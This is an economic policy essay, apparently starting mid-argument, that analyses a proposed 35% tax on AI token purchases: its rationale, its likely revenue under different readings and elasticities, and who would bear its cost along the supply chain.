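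Michel is right that the two inputs look the same on the company's books, because $100 of wages that brought in $105 would have produced the same tax bill. Acemoglu and his coauthors are right that an investment earning an ordinary return can escape corporate tax, while the worker who receives the $100 still owes income tax and payroll tax on it. Much of the dispute is about whether to count only the employer's taxes or also those of the person it pays.

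Some shareholders also pay tax on a company's profit, and defenders of the current system often add that tax to the company's. A company pays $21 in corporate tax on $100 of taxable profit. If it pays the remaining $79 as a dividend to an investor in the top bracket, she owes 23.8% of that, or about $19. The total is close to $40, roughly what a top earner would owe in federal tax on an extra $100 of salary, so by this measure capital doesn't look undertaxed. But many shareholders don't pay this second layer of tax. Pension funds and university endowments owe little or nothing on their dividends, and an investor whose shares go up owes nothing on the gain until she sells them.

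A business that buys AI by the token doesn't own the software or the chips, so it deducts its AI bill in the year it pays, as it could before 2017. The generous depreciation rules help whoever buys the chips, usually an AI company or a cloud provider, and customers benefit only if that company lowers its prices. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence about the tax on an AI bill and a poor basis for calculating a token tax rate.

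Michel does accept one significant asymmetry, the employer's half of payroll tax. That is only 7.65% of the wage, and employers probably recover much of it by paying lower wages. Even if they recovered none of it, it would justify a token tax of about 8%.

### Correcting the imbalance directly

If the tax system does favor machines, changing the tax rates on labor and capital might be a better remedy than a tax on AI. Acemoglu and his coauthors modeled which rates would make households best off while raising a fixed amount of revenue. They found rates of about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, almost the reverse of the current pattern. They estimate that moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%.

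They also calculated that the best tax on automation, if the government left its other taxes alone, would be 10.15%. It would raise employment by 1.14%, less than a third as much as the broader reform, but would raise labor's share of national income by 1.93 percentage points, compared with 0.78 under the broader reform. According to this model, a legislator who mainly cares about jobs should prefer the broader reform, while one who cares more about how income is divided has some reason to prefer the automation tax.

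In the same model, the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 for each job they created, the MIT Stone Center reports. A labor tax cut with the same total cost would have created jobs for less than $46,000 each, partly because it would have given companies less reason to automate.

Michel starts from the opposite diagnosis but also wants lower income and payroll taxes. He would pair them with spending cuts rather than the higher taxes on capital in the model. He adds that if Congress is worried about untaxed AI fortunes, it should reform existing taxes so that they tax the money when its owners spend it. Both sides would therefore narrow the gap by lowering taxes on work, which Bridgewater also suggests as one use for the token tax revenue.

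### Lower rates and the reasons for them

The model's 10.15% tax is a useful yardstick for 35% because, under it, a company would replace a worker with a machine only if doing so cut the cost of the task by more than 10.15%. The tax is meant to stop what economists call "so-so automation", which displaces workers without making production much cheaper.

A token tax has a similar effect if sellers add all of it to their prices. At 35%, a company saves money by switching only if AI is at least 26% cheaper than the worker before tax. For the worker who costs $107,650, AI would have to cost less than about $79,700. Companies would therefore turn down replacements that saved a fifth of the cost before tax, which are worthwhile in the model. A token tax of about 11% would reproduce the model's threshold.

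This benchmark is rough because the paper is from 2020 and covers automation in general. A token tax would also fall on AI that helps workers without replacing them. If a hospital pays for AI that writes up a nurse's notes, the tax makes it more expensive to equip her, even though no machine is competing for her job. The argument from equal treatment is weak in such cases, and a rate chosen for AI that replaces people will be too high for AI that assists them.

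Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, reached almost the same number by a simpler route. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he gives the example of a 10% surcharge on token charges, which he says would roughly match the 10% that employers pay in payroll taxes. The two main payroll taxes come to 7.65%, so his figure is rounded up generously, although employers also pay for unemployment insurance. He leaves out income tax and the worker's half of payroll taxes. He writes that DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay the tax, and he wants the government to start collecting it now because displaced workers will need costly support and nobody yet knows what form would be best.

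Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a much lower rate. Allwork.Space reports that he floated a 3% federal tax on revenue from model use in response to unemployment caused by AI, but doesn't explain how he chose 3%. The tax is meant to raise money for people who lose out, so there is no reason to expect its rate to match the tax on a wage. Anthropic would be among the largest payers, which gives him an interest in a low rate, but also in opposing the tax altogether.

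Amodei mentions neither the 3% nor a token tax in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would begin with better data on job losses and with incentives to keep people employed, including tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs and insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. He would turn to long-term income support, paid for by "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

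Amodei also says in the essay that he thinks powerful AI may make economic growth so fast and robust that the main problem becomes sharing it. If he is right, the growth lost to a high tax would matter less than it does today, which could justify raising the rate far above 3% once such growth arrives. The argument doesn't support a 35% rate now.

Casar's bill follows that order, with rates of 2% and 3% that rise if unemployment does. Many economists think taxing corporate profits would be more efficient, because companies could then use as much AI as was profitable before tax. Casar replied, in the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that AI use would grow along with unemployment, whereas profits might have nothing to do with AI. He is right that profits are a loose measure of AI use, but AI use can also grow quickly without employment falling. Tying the rate to unemployment addresses that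 problem better than the choice of what to tax does.

Gates's worry about lost revenue is the hardest to address with any of these rates. Suppose AI can do the $100,000 worker's job for $10,000 a year. A 35% tax won't save the job, because the AI would still cost only $13,500. The tax would raise $3,500, while the worker and her employer used to pay about $28,500 in taxes. A token tax would have to be about 285% to replace that money.

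The government would recover much more from the employer, which now spends about $94,000 less a year. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, it owes nearly $20,000 in extra corporate tax. If competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, most of that revenue disappears.

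## Estimating the revenue

Nobody can check Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate without first deciding what it measures. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net both write "by 2030" without saying whether the money would come in one year or several, whether it includes sales outside the United States, or how Bridgewater assumed AI would grow and customers would react. Bridgewater's short summaries of its August paper and its talks don't cover these points either.

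The wording slightly favors a cumulative total, because someone who meant a yearly sum would normally say "$600 billion a year by 2030". But a reporter condensing a conversation could easily drop "a year", and investors often describe a market by its size in a single future year. A drafter has to work through both readings.

### A yearly sum or a total

Dividing the revenue by the rate gives the tax base. $600 billion divided by 0.35 is $1,714 billion, or about $1.7 trillion.

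If the $600 billion is for 2030 alone, customers would have to spend $1.7 trillion on taxable AI that year, before tax. US consumer spending is about $21.4 trillion, or 68% of GDP, according to Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance. GDP is therefore about $31.5 trillion, and taxable AI spending would equal more than 5% of it.

If the $600 billion is a total for 2027 to 2030, the tax base averages about $430 billion a year, but AI spending would be much higher at the end than at the start. If it doubled every year, the base would be $114 billion in 2027, $229 billion in 2028, $457 billion in 2029 and $914 billion in 2030. The tax would then raise $320 billion in 2030, more than half of the four-year total.

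Applying the same doubling backward from a base of $1.7 trillion in 2030 gives revenue of about $1.1 trillion over the four years. The two readings therefore differ by a factor of slightly less than two, rather than the factor of four that the averages suggest. A firm promoting the tax would probably not advertise $600 billion if its own numbers implied a total of $1.1 trillion, which is another small reason to think that $600 billion is the total.

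A later start would make the total harder to reach. If Congress passed the law in 2027 and collection began in January 2028, the whole sum would have to be raised in three years. If spending were still doubling, the tax base in 2030 would have to be about $980 billion.

The estimate depends as much on where the taxed customers are as on the period it covers. If the tax covers only customers billed in the US, and they make up half of the market, worldwide AI spending would have to be twice the tax base, or $3.4 trillion in 2030 on the yearly reading. If Bridgewater counted American companies' sales everywhere, $1.7 trillion would be enough, but the estimate would then include purchases that other governments may want to tax.

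How hard the target is to reach also depends on how the rate is defined. If the 35% is a markup on the companies' price, the $1.7 trillion is their own revenue, excluding the tax. If it is 35% of everything they collect, the $1.7 trillion includes the tax, and they need only $1.1 trillion in revenue of their own. The calculations below assume a markup.

### What AI companies sell now

AI companies' sales are growing so fast that any figure is out of date within months. OpenAI said at the end of March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month. In early April, Anthropic said its run-rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. (A run-rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a growing company's run-rate is higher than its sales over the past twelve months.) Together the two companies were selling at a rate of about $54 billion a year in the spring.

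Other companies also sell AI, but some, such as Google and Microsoft, report much of their AI revenue within larger businesses such as cloud computing. The starting figure of $100 billion for taxable spending in 2026 is therefore a round number used for the calculation. The true figure could easily be twice that, and a revenue estimate for an actual bill should start from audited sales.

An estimate of those sales should count each dollar only once. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a laboratory's model, and the cloud company passes $70 of it to the laboratory. If both record what they receive as AI revenue, the total is $170, and a 35% tax appears to raise $59.50. But the bank spent only $100, so the tax on its purchase is $35. If the laboratory then pays the cloud company $40 to rent the chips that run the model, the cloud company may report that as AI revenue too, raising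 the apparent total to $210.

Forecasts of "AI spending" often include a lot of spending that a tax on use wouldn't cover. Gartner, a market research firm, predicted in January 2026 that the world would spend about $2.5 trillion on AI that year. That is already well above $1.7 trillion, but more than half of it was for infrastructure such as servers and data centers. The cost of that infrastructure would enter the tax base later, as part of what customers paid for AI.

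Jensen told clients early in 2026 that he expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion during the year, compared with $410 billion in 2025. This investment isn't taxable AI revenue, but it gives some idea of the revenue the companies are preparing for. If AI companies spent half of their revenue on computing, sales of $1.7 trillion would pay for about $860 billion of computing a year, which is more than the $650 billion expected for 2026, but not wildly more. However, some of the new data centers will serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and companies can overestimate demand.

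### The growth each reading requires

The growth needed to reach $600 billion depends heavily on current spending. The table shows the yearly growth needed from 2026 to 2030 for four possible starting levels, assuming a constant growth rate and no reaction to the tax.

| Taxable AI spending in 2026 | Growth needed for $600 billion in 2030 alone | Growth needed for $600 billion over 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
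| $50 billion | 142% a year | 108% a year |
| $100 billion | 103% a year | 68% a year |
| $200 billion | 71% a year | 33% a year |
| $400 billion | 44% a year | 3% a year |

For the tax to raise $600 billion a year, spending would have to roughly double from $100 billion four years in a row. Anthropic's revenue run-rate more than tripled in the first months of 2026, so doubling in a year is plausible for one company. It gets harder each time for a whole industry, because the last doubling would have to add more than $850 billion of spending in a single year. That money would most likely come from what companies now spend on staff and other software.

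Companies' own targets and outside forecasts are mostly lower than $1.7 trillion. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030. On the yearly reading, it would take about six companies of that size to reach $1.7 trillion. Bain & Company, a consultancy, estimated in September 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power needed to meet demand, and that it would probably fall $800 billion short. A 35% tax on the remaining $1.2 trillion would raise $420 billion. Bain's revenue forecast may be too low because it predates the sharp growth of early 2026, but it covers the whole world and not just the US.

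A study of AI and investment risk, summarized by Altiorem, gives a higher figure. It assumes AI revenue of $3 trillion and calculates that a 3% tax would raise $90 billion. A 35% tax on the same base would raise $1.05 trillion before any change in behavior. However, the $3 trillion is an assumption chosen to test a tax, so it doesn't support Bridgewater's estimate.

The study is more useful for judging what the revenue could pay for. It compares the $90 billion with the consumer spending that would disappear as people lost jobs or moved into insecure work. In its mildest scenario, the tax covers at most 35% of the loss, which implies a loss of at least $257 billion. In its harshest scenario, the tax covers only 3% of a loss of about $3 trillion. A full $600 billion a year would be more than twice the $257 billion but only a fifth of the $3 trillion.

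Another way to test the base is to work out the price per token it implies. Goldman Sachs expects token use to rise about 24 times by 2030, to roughly 120 quadrillion, according to TFTC, a bitcoin news site. That has to be a monthly figure, since Google said in 2025 that it alone was processing more than a quadrillion tokens a month. A base of $1.7 trillion spread over 1,440 quadrillion tokens a year works out at $1.19 per million tokens. If half of the tokens were free or used by AI companies themselves, the paid half would have to average $2.38 per million.

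If prices didn't change, 24 times the tokens would mean 24 times the spending, and $71 billion of sales today would be enough to reach $1.7 trillion. But token prices have tended to fall. With the same growth in tokens, starting sales of $100 billion would grow to about $980 billion in 2030 if the average price fell by 20% a year, but only $310 billion if it fell by 40%. The 35% tax would raise $344 billion in the first case and $109 billion in the second. A forecast of token use is therefore of little help in estimating revenue from a percentage tax without a forecast of prices.

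The average price could also rise, even if every model became cheaper. Customers who move from a small model to an advanced one pay more per token, and AI agents may take on work that companies will pay a lot for. This is the main way the yearly reading could prove correct. It is plausible, but it depends on AI companies keeping their customers on expensive models.

### Jensen's warning about growth

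Jensen himself has doubts about that. In the July 28 recording, he discussed the capital crunch and what Bridgewater calls "emerging risks to frontier labs' revenue growth" from regulation, adoption challenges and cheaper models. He still expected the labs' models to keep improving.

Each of these risks affects the tax estimate differently. If businesses adopt AI slowly, they buy fewer tokens. If customers switch to cheaper models, they may buy just as many tokens, but at lower prices, so a percentage tax collects less. Some of the cheaper models are open-weight, and the tax may not reach them. A shortage of capital could limit how much computing the laboratories can sell, though scarce computing might also keep prices up. A 35% tax is itself a government intervention that would slow sales growth, so an estimate that ignored customers' reactions would leave out a risk of the kind Jensen described.

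Even a moderate slowdown in the industry's growth would greatly reduce the revenue, because growth compounds. If the industry grew by 103% a year from $100 billion in 2026, the tax would raise the full $600 billion in 2030. At 80% a year, it would raise $367 billion. At 60% a year, the industry would still be one of the fastest-growing in the world, but the tax would raise $229 billion, less than 40% of the full amount.

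Bridgewater can consistently warn about slower growth and estimate the revenue that fast growth would bring. Both trade reports put the revenue at "as much as" $600 billion, which suggests the top of a range. To write a budget, legislators would also need a central estimate and a low one.

### How customers would react

The figures so far are static estimates, calculated as if the tax would not change anyone's behavior. In practice, customers would buy less if prices rose by 35%. The size of the drop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%.

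Suppose that sellers add the whole tax to their prices and that the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price. The price rises to 1.35 times its old level, so the quantity falls to 1.35^(−*e*) of its old level. The tax on each unit is unaffected, which means revenue falls in proportion to the quantity:

Revenue = $600 billion × 1.35^(−*e*)

| Elasticity | Fall in AI use | Tax revenue | What AI companies receive after tax |
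|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $600 billion | $1,714 billion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $516 billion | $1,475 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $444 billion | $1,270 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $329 billion | $941 billion |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same $1,714 billion as before but get 26% less AI. The government collects $444 billion, and the AI companies' sales fall by the same amount. With an elasticity of 2, customers also cut their total spending, and the companies' sales fall by more than twice what the government collects.

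The best available estimate of the short-run elasticity is slightly above 1, in the middle of the table. A group of economists led by Mert Demirer published it in December 2025 and described it as preliminary. They used data from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. At an elasticity of 1.1, the tax would raise about $430 billion.

That number could overstate or understate the effect of a 35% tax. When the price of one model changes, some customers switch to a rival. A tax on all models would give them much less reason to switch, so an elasticity that includes such switching overstates the effect. A short-run estimate understates it by missing companies' slower decisions. An insurer with a working AI system will probably not remove it in the month the tax starts, but two years later it may choose a smaller model or not automate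 the next department.

Demand for AI would be least sensitive to the tax where AI is already much cheaper than the workers it replaces. An employer who can replace a $100,000 worker with $10,000 of AI will do so with or without the tax. If the AI costs $85,000, the tax raises its cost to $114,750 and the employer will probably keep the worker. If AI prices keep falling up to 2030, demand will be less sensitive in more uses, which supports the higher revenue estimates. But falling prices also shrink the tax base, so a legislator who assumes low elasticity because AI is cheap shouldn't also assume the larger base that higher prices would produce.

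A lot of AI use doesn't replace any workers, and some of it is worth little more than it costs. A developer may run an agent on the same problem five times and keep the best answer. With a 35% tax, she might run it three times. AI companies encourage this kind of use while it is cheap, but it would be among the first uses that customers cut.

The reaction also reduces the gain from choosing a high rate. On the same base, with an elasticity of 1, a 10% tax would raise $156 billion and a 35% tax would raise $444 billion, which is 2.9 times the revenue for a rate 3.5 times as high. With an elasticity of 2, the 35% tax would raise only 2.3 times as much as the 10% tax. A 3% tax like the one Amodei floated would raise about $50 billion with an elasticity of 1. Under any plausible reaction, a low rate would raise much less revenue than 35%.

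A tax rate can be so high that a lower one would raise more revenue. If the elasticity *e* is constant and greater than 1, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(*e* − 1), which is 100% for an elasticity of 2. A 35% tax would be past the peak only if the elasticity were above about 3.9, far higher than the measured figure. Bridgewater's rate may be too high for other reasons, but a lower one probably wouldn't raise more.

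The formula assumes that sellers pass on the full 35%, but they might absorb part of it by cutting their pre-tax prices. Customers would then use more AI than the table shows, but each unit would yield less tax. The formula also assumes that the tax affects the 2030 base only through customers' reactions that year. If the tax reduced investment from 2027 onward, AI companies would have less computing power to sell and possibly worse models, and the loss to the base would grow over time. An elasticity estimated from a few months of price changes can't measure that loss.

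### Paid use that escapes the tax

Some customers would keep using AI but stop paying the tax, most likely by moving work to open-weight models on their own machines, buying through foreign subsidiaries, or buying from sellers that relabel AI charges as something else.

The estimate should deduct untaxed use only if the base included it. If Bridgewater calculated its $1.7 trillion from a forecast of sales, that figure already excludes free use and AI companies' internal use. Subtracting them would make the estimate too low, and a law that managed to tax them would raise extra money.

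The revenue estimate could similarly count one loss twice. An elasticity measured from token purchases already includes the loss when a company stops buying tokens and installs an open-weight model, but an elasticity measured from all AI use doesn't. The short-run estimates by Demirer and his colleagues probably include few such moves, because buying machines and hiring people to run them takes time. A separate deduction is therefore reasonable, but a smaller one than the total amount of untaxed AI would suggest.

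Nobody can know the size of this deduction before the tax exists. But the companies best able to leave the taxed market are also its largest customers. If a tenth of customers account for half of all spending, and a third of those customers' purchases escape the tax, the government loses about 17% of the tax's revenue even if everyone else pays in full. The scenarios below use losses of 10% to 30%.

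Customers could also avoid the tax by paying early. If Congress passed the law in June and the tax began in January, a bank could buy three years of AI credits in December. Congress can prevent this by taxing tokens when customers use them, regardless of when they paid. Without such a rule, the first year's revenue could fall well short of expectations.

### The tax revenue lost elsewhere

The government wouldn't keep all the money, because a tax on AI use would reduce what it collects from other taxes. Suppose a profitable retailer pays $100 of token tax. It deducts the $100 from its taxable income and owes $21 less in corporate tax. If it makes up for the cost by giving smaller raises, its profit recovers, but its workers owe less income and payroll tax.

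Congress's official estimators, the Joint Committee on Taxation and the Congressional Budget Office, subtract a standard percentage from the revenue of a new excise tax to account for this effect. They assume that the tax doesn't change the total size of the economy in dollars. If more of that total goes to the excise tax, less is left for wages and profits, so the government collects less tax on them. The committee publishes the percentage for each year. It was 25% for a long time, and in recent years it has been between about 20% and 25%.

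With a 25% offset, a token tax that collects $444 billion would add $333 billion to the government's total revenue. With a 20% offset, it would add $355 billion. The 25% offset would reduce Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate to $450 billion, even if no customer changed their behavior. The press accounts don't show whether the firm has already made this deduction, but estimates by people outside government often leave it out.

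The true loss from a token tax could be smaller in the early years. If AI companies absorbed the tax and weren't making taxable profits, deducting it would save them little corporate tax. By 2030, though, an industry with $1.7 trillion in sales would presumably include some very profitable companies.

The standard deduction also leaves out the tax the government would collect on wages if the token tax kept people in work. Suppose the elasticity is 1, so AI companies lose $444 billion of sales, and employers spend a tenth of that on workers instead. At the 26% tax wedge on a $100,000 wage, this would bring in about $12 billion. The correction is small unless the tax saves far more jobs than that, and saving more jobs would leave less AI to tax.

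A bill's official estimate might also be lower than Bridgewater's because the Joint Committee starts from the Congressional Budget Office's economic forecast, and government forecasters are unlikely to build in AI sales of $1.7 trillion by 2030 until they see more evidence. A sponsor who promised $600 billion could get an official figure that is a fraction of that, which would matter a great deal if the bill committed the money in advance.

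### Scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below are illustrative and are not Bridgewater's. They apply the corrections one after another, starting from a base of $1,714 billion under the yearly reading, or $914 billion under the total reading if spending doubles each year. The net figures subtract 25% for lost income and payroll tax.

For comparison, federal payroll taxes and other social insurance contributions raised about $1.75 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. If they grew 4% a year, they would reach roughly $2.1 trillion in 2030. The last column uses that figure.

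| Scenario | Elasticity | Paid use that escapes | Tax collected in 2030 | Net revenue | Net revenue as share of payroll taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion in 2030, no reaction | 0 | 0% | $600 billion | $450 billion | 21% |
| $600 billion in 2030, mild reaction | 0.5 | 10% | $465 billion | $349 billion | 16% |
| $600 billion in 2030, stronger reaction | 1 | 20% | $356 billion | $267 billion | 13% |
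| $600 billion over four years, no reaction | 0 | 0% | $320 billion | $240 billion | 11% |
| $600 billion over four years, stronger reaction | 1 | 20% | $190 billion | $142 billion | 7% |
| $600 billion over four years, very strong reaction | 2 | 30% | $123 billion | $92 billion | 4% |

Only an elasticity near 1 is supported by any measurement, so the two rows marked "stronger reaction" are the most useful for planning. They give net revenue of $142 billion to $267 billion in 2030. That is a large sum compared with the corporate income tax, which raised about $450 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, but even $267 billion is less than half of $600 billion.

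The revenue estimate depends more on the size of the tax base than on the reaction to the tax. Assuming a stronger reaction instead of none reduces net revenue by about 40%. Sales growth of 60% a year instead of 103% would reduce it by more than 60%, and falling token prices could do the same. A legislator with limited time should therefore ask Bridgewater about its sales forecast before its elasticity assumption.

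Net revenue of $267 billion could make labor cheaper by paying for a cut of about an eighth in payroll taxes, if the government spent none of it on AI shares. That would lower the combined 15.3% rate by slightly less than 2 percentage points.

However, payroll taxes might raise less than $2.1 trillion if automation shrinks the tax base, as Irwin and colleagues fear. If taxable wages were a tenth lower than expected in 2030, payroll taxes would raise about $210 billion less. Covering that shortfall would take nearly four-fifths of the $267 billion, leaving the rest to replace lost income tax and buy shares.

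## Working out who bears the cost

AI companies would probably send most of the token tax to the government, because they already bill the customers. But they could recover some or all of it by raising prices or pushing their suppliers for better terms, and their shareholders would bear only the rest. Businesses that pay more for AI could in turn charge their own customers more or give their workers smaller raises. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up poorer because of a tax.

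Whether the law makes the AI company or its customer owe the tax has little effect on who bears the cost. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and the tax on them is $3.50. If the company owes the tax, it will try to charge $13.50. If the customer owes it, she pays $10 to the company and $3.50 to the government, and she is just as likely to cut back or ask for a discount. Congress can therefore collect the tax from whoever is easiest to collect from.

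### The split between buyers and sellers

In a competitive market, the side that finds it harder to walk away bears more of the tax. The demand elasticity, Ed, measures this for customers. The supply elasticity, Es, does the same for sellers: it is the percentage by which they cut what they offer when the price they keep falls by 1%. For a small tax:

Buyers' share = Es / (Es + Ed)

The rule holds because buyers and sellers have to trade the same quantity. If the price to buyers rises by *b* percent, they buy Ed × *b* percent less. If the price sellers keep falls by *s* percent, they offer Es × *s* percent less. The two reductions must be equal, and *b* and *s* together make up the tax, so the side with the larger elasticity has the smaller price change.

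If the elasticity of supply (Es) is 3 and the elasticity of demand (Ed) is 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax. A 35% tax raises the price by 26.25%, so a firm with a $1 million AI bill pays about $262,500 more for the same amount of AI. Deducting the extra cost saves the firm about $55,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate, which leaves it about $207,000 worse off.

For a tax as large as 35%, the rule is only an approximation. If both elasticities are constant across prices, the tax multiplies the price buyers pay by exactly 1.35^(Es/(Es + Ed)). For the firm in the example, that is an increase of 25.2%, or about $252,000 before the deduction.

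| Es | Ed | Buyers' share under the rule | Price rise under the rule | Exact price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 86% | 30% | 29% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 32% | 31% |

The approximation is off by a percentage point or two, while a different guess about the elasticities can move the answer by twenty.

In practice the firm would buy less AI. With a demand elasticity of 1, it would still spend $1 million but get 20% less. It would lose about $225,000 before the deduction, compared with $252,000 if it bought the same amount as before, because it would drop the uses it valued least.

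Bridgewater's estimate implies $1.7 trillion of AI sales if the $600 billion is for 2030 alone. Under the same method, customers in that market would lose about $386 billion, and AI companies and their suppliers about $111 billion. The government would collect $444 billion. The remaining $53 billion would be deadweight loss, the net value lost when the tax prevents AI use that was worth more than it cost to provide. Irwin and colleagues list both pass-through and deadweight loss among the things researchers still need to model for a token tax, so these figures show the possible scale of the losses and revenue under assumed elasticities and aren't a forecast.

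### What is known about the elasticities

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run demand elasticity of just above 1. That estimate includes customers switching between providers of the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower, and buyers would probably bear more than 75% of a general tax.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens bought through OpenRouter, reports a much lower figure. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that estimate is right and Es is 3, buyers would bear about 98% of the tax. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better. Customers may use them heavily despite the price, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

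Other evidence suggests a higher elasticity in the long run. Companies are spending more on AI as tokens get cheaper (Rogelberg 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). If the lower prices caused the extra spending, the elasticity is above 1. However, models also improved over the same period, which would have increased demand even if prices hadn't changed. An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable figure to plan with, but it is uncertain.

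The supply elasticity is harder to estimate because it depends on how much time has passed since the tax began. In the first months, owners would keep running their existing data centers at any price above operating costs. Supply would hardly change, so in theory sellers would bear nearly all of the tax. Over several years, investors would build fewer data centers if the price after tax didn't repay their investment. AI would then become scarcer and more expensive, and buyers would bear more of the tax.

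Customers' first bills might show the opposite pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, mostly keep the launch price for as long as the model is on sale. Weighted by use, closed models had a 0.9% chance of a price change in any week, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. If sellers left their list prices alone and added the tax to the invoice, customers would at first pay the full 35%. If this left computers idle, sellers could price their next models lower, so the first few invoices may not show how the tax is split in the long run.

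### AI companies and their suppliers

The rule also assumes many competing sellers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, reports that the market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over the three years to the end of the period it covered. That is equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five, so competition increased but there were still few sellers.

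A company with little competition may absorb more of the tax than the rule implies. Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million tokens to run and sells for $10, and sales fall by the same amount with each $1 price increase, reaching zero at $15. With a 35% tax, the company would make the most profit by charging customers about $10.88, including the tax. Customers would pay 88 cents more per million tokens, and the company would keep $1.94 less. But if each 1% price increase instead reduced sales by 2%, the company would do best to raise the price by the full 35%.

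Sellers of open-weight models could absorb less of the tax. Anyone with the hardware can offer such a model, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 providers for some of them. This competition keeps prices close to cost, so sellers would pass most of the tax on to customers.

The same economists found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet made up less than 30% of use. Customers who turn down a 90% saving are presumably paying for something the ability scores don't measure, such as reliability or trust in the seller. This suggests that closed-model companies could pass on much of the tax. The tax also wouldn't change the relative prices of models that customers rent. If a closed model costs $10 and an open-weight one $1, they would cost $13.50 and $1.35 with the tax, so the open-weight one would still be 90% cheaper. Open-weight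 models that customers run on their own machines are more important competition, because the tax might not apply to them. Large customers could use that option to bargain for discounts, but small ones mostly couldn't.

Any part of the tax that AI companies can't pass on lowers the value of their shares, even if the companies aren't profitable, because investors are paying for future profits. Government purchases of AI shares could offset some of this loss for shareholders. The companies would also have less money to train new models, so later customers can bear some of the cost too, by getting worse models than they would have had.

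Suppliers are in a stronger financial position. Ramzanali points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from selling AI infrastructure and products that distribute AI. If AI companies sold 20% fewer tokens, they would need fewer chips. A chipmaker with a wide profit margin could cut its prices and still make a profit. A cloud company with thin margins on a service couldn't, although it might rent the same computers to other customers. The suppliers that would lose most are those that now charge much more than their products cost to make and whose products have few uses outside AI. Alphabet would bear the cost both as a supplier and as a developer of models.

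### Business customers and households

For most employers, the tax would be small at today's level of AI use. Firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). Even if all of this were taxable and sellers passed on the whole tax, it would cost employers about $720 per employee. The cost would be much larger if AI spending grew as fast as Bridgewater's estimate may require. Spending of $1.7 trillion, spread over the same number of employees, would be about $12,700 each, and the full tax on it would be about $4,400 each.

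A business can pass the tax on to customers most easily when its competitors face the same increase. If every supermarket in a city uses AI to manage its stock, they can all raise prices a little without losing shoppers to each other. An American design firm bidding against a Canadian one has less choice if Canada has no token tax. The American firm has to accept lower profits or pay its staff less, and it may still lose the contract.

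Uber and Amazon have already limited employees' AI use to reduce their token bills, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). The same article describes research by Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, who compared stock prices with the growth of AI use. Investors appeared to expect AI to benefit airlines, cruise lines, retailers and banks as well as technology companies. If they are right, the shareholders who lose from a token tax will include many who own no AI stocks. However, the research measures only expectations, and its usage data covers about 2% of the world's AI use.

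Households would bear the tax directly through their own AI subscriptions and indirectly as shoppers, workers and shareholders. A company might raise the price of a $20 chatbot plan to $25, or keep the price and let subscribers ask fewer questions. The lower limit is harder to see but leaves heavy users just as badly off. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices would push out people who can only just afford AI. A family that drops its subscription pays no tax on it, so its loss wouldn't appear in a table of tax payments.

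### How the tax builds up along a supply chain

AI often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Demirer and colleagues describe a chain that runs from model developers to the companies that host the models, and then to marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Software makers can also be part of the chain. If the law taxed every sale of an AI service, companies later in the chain would pay tax on a price that already included the tax from earlier sales.

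For example, an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software maker, which adds $100 of work and sells an AI tool to a consultancy. The consultancy adds another $100 of work and sells the result to a retailer as an AI service. The table assumes each seller passes on the whole 35% tax.

| Seller | Price before its own tax, no credits | Tax it sends, no credits | Price before its own tax, with credits | Tax it sends, with credits |
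|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $100 | $35 | $100 | $35 |
| Software maker | $235 | $82 | $200 | $35 |
| Consultancy | $417 | $146 | $300 | $35 |
| **Total tax** | | **$263** | | **$105** |

Without credits, the retailer pays $563 for something that would have cost $300, an effective tax rate of 88%. A single company that did all three jobs would owe $105 in tax. The tax would therefore favor large companies that build and sell everything themselves, and push smaller ones to merge. It could ruin a marketplace like OpenRouter, which charges a fee of 5.5%. A developer would pay about $190 for $100 of tokens bought through the marketplace, compared with $135 if bought directly.

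Credits fix this as they do in a value-added tax, the kind of sales tax most rich countries use. Each seller calculates 35% of its sale and subtracts the tax on its own purchases. The software maker owes $70 on its $200 sale, subtracts the $35 tax on its tokens and pays the remaining $35. Buyers need a proper invoice to claim the credit, so they have a reason to report sellers' prices accurately.

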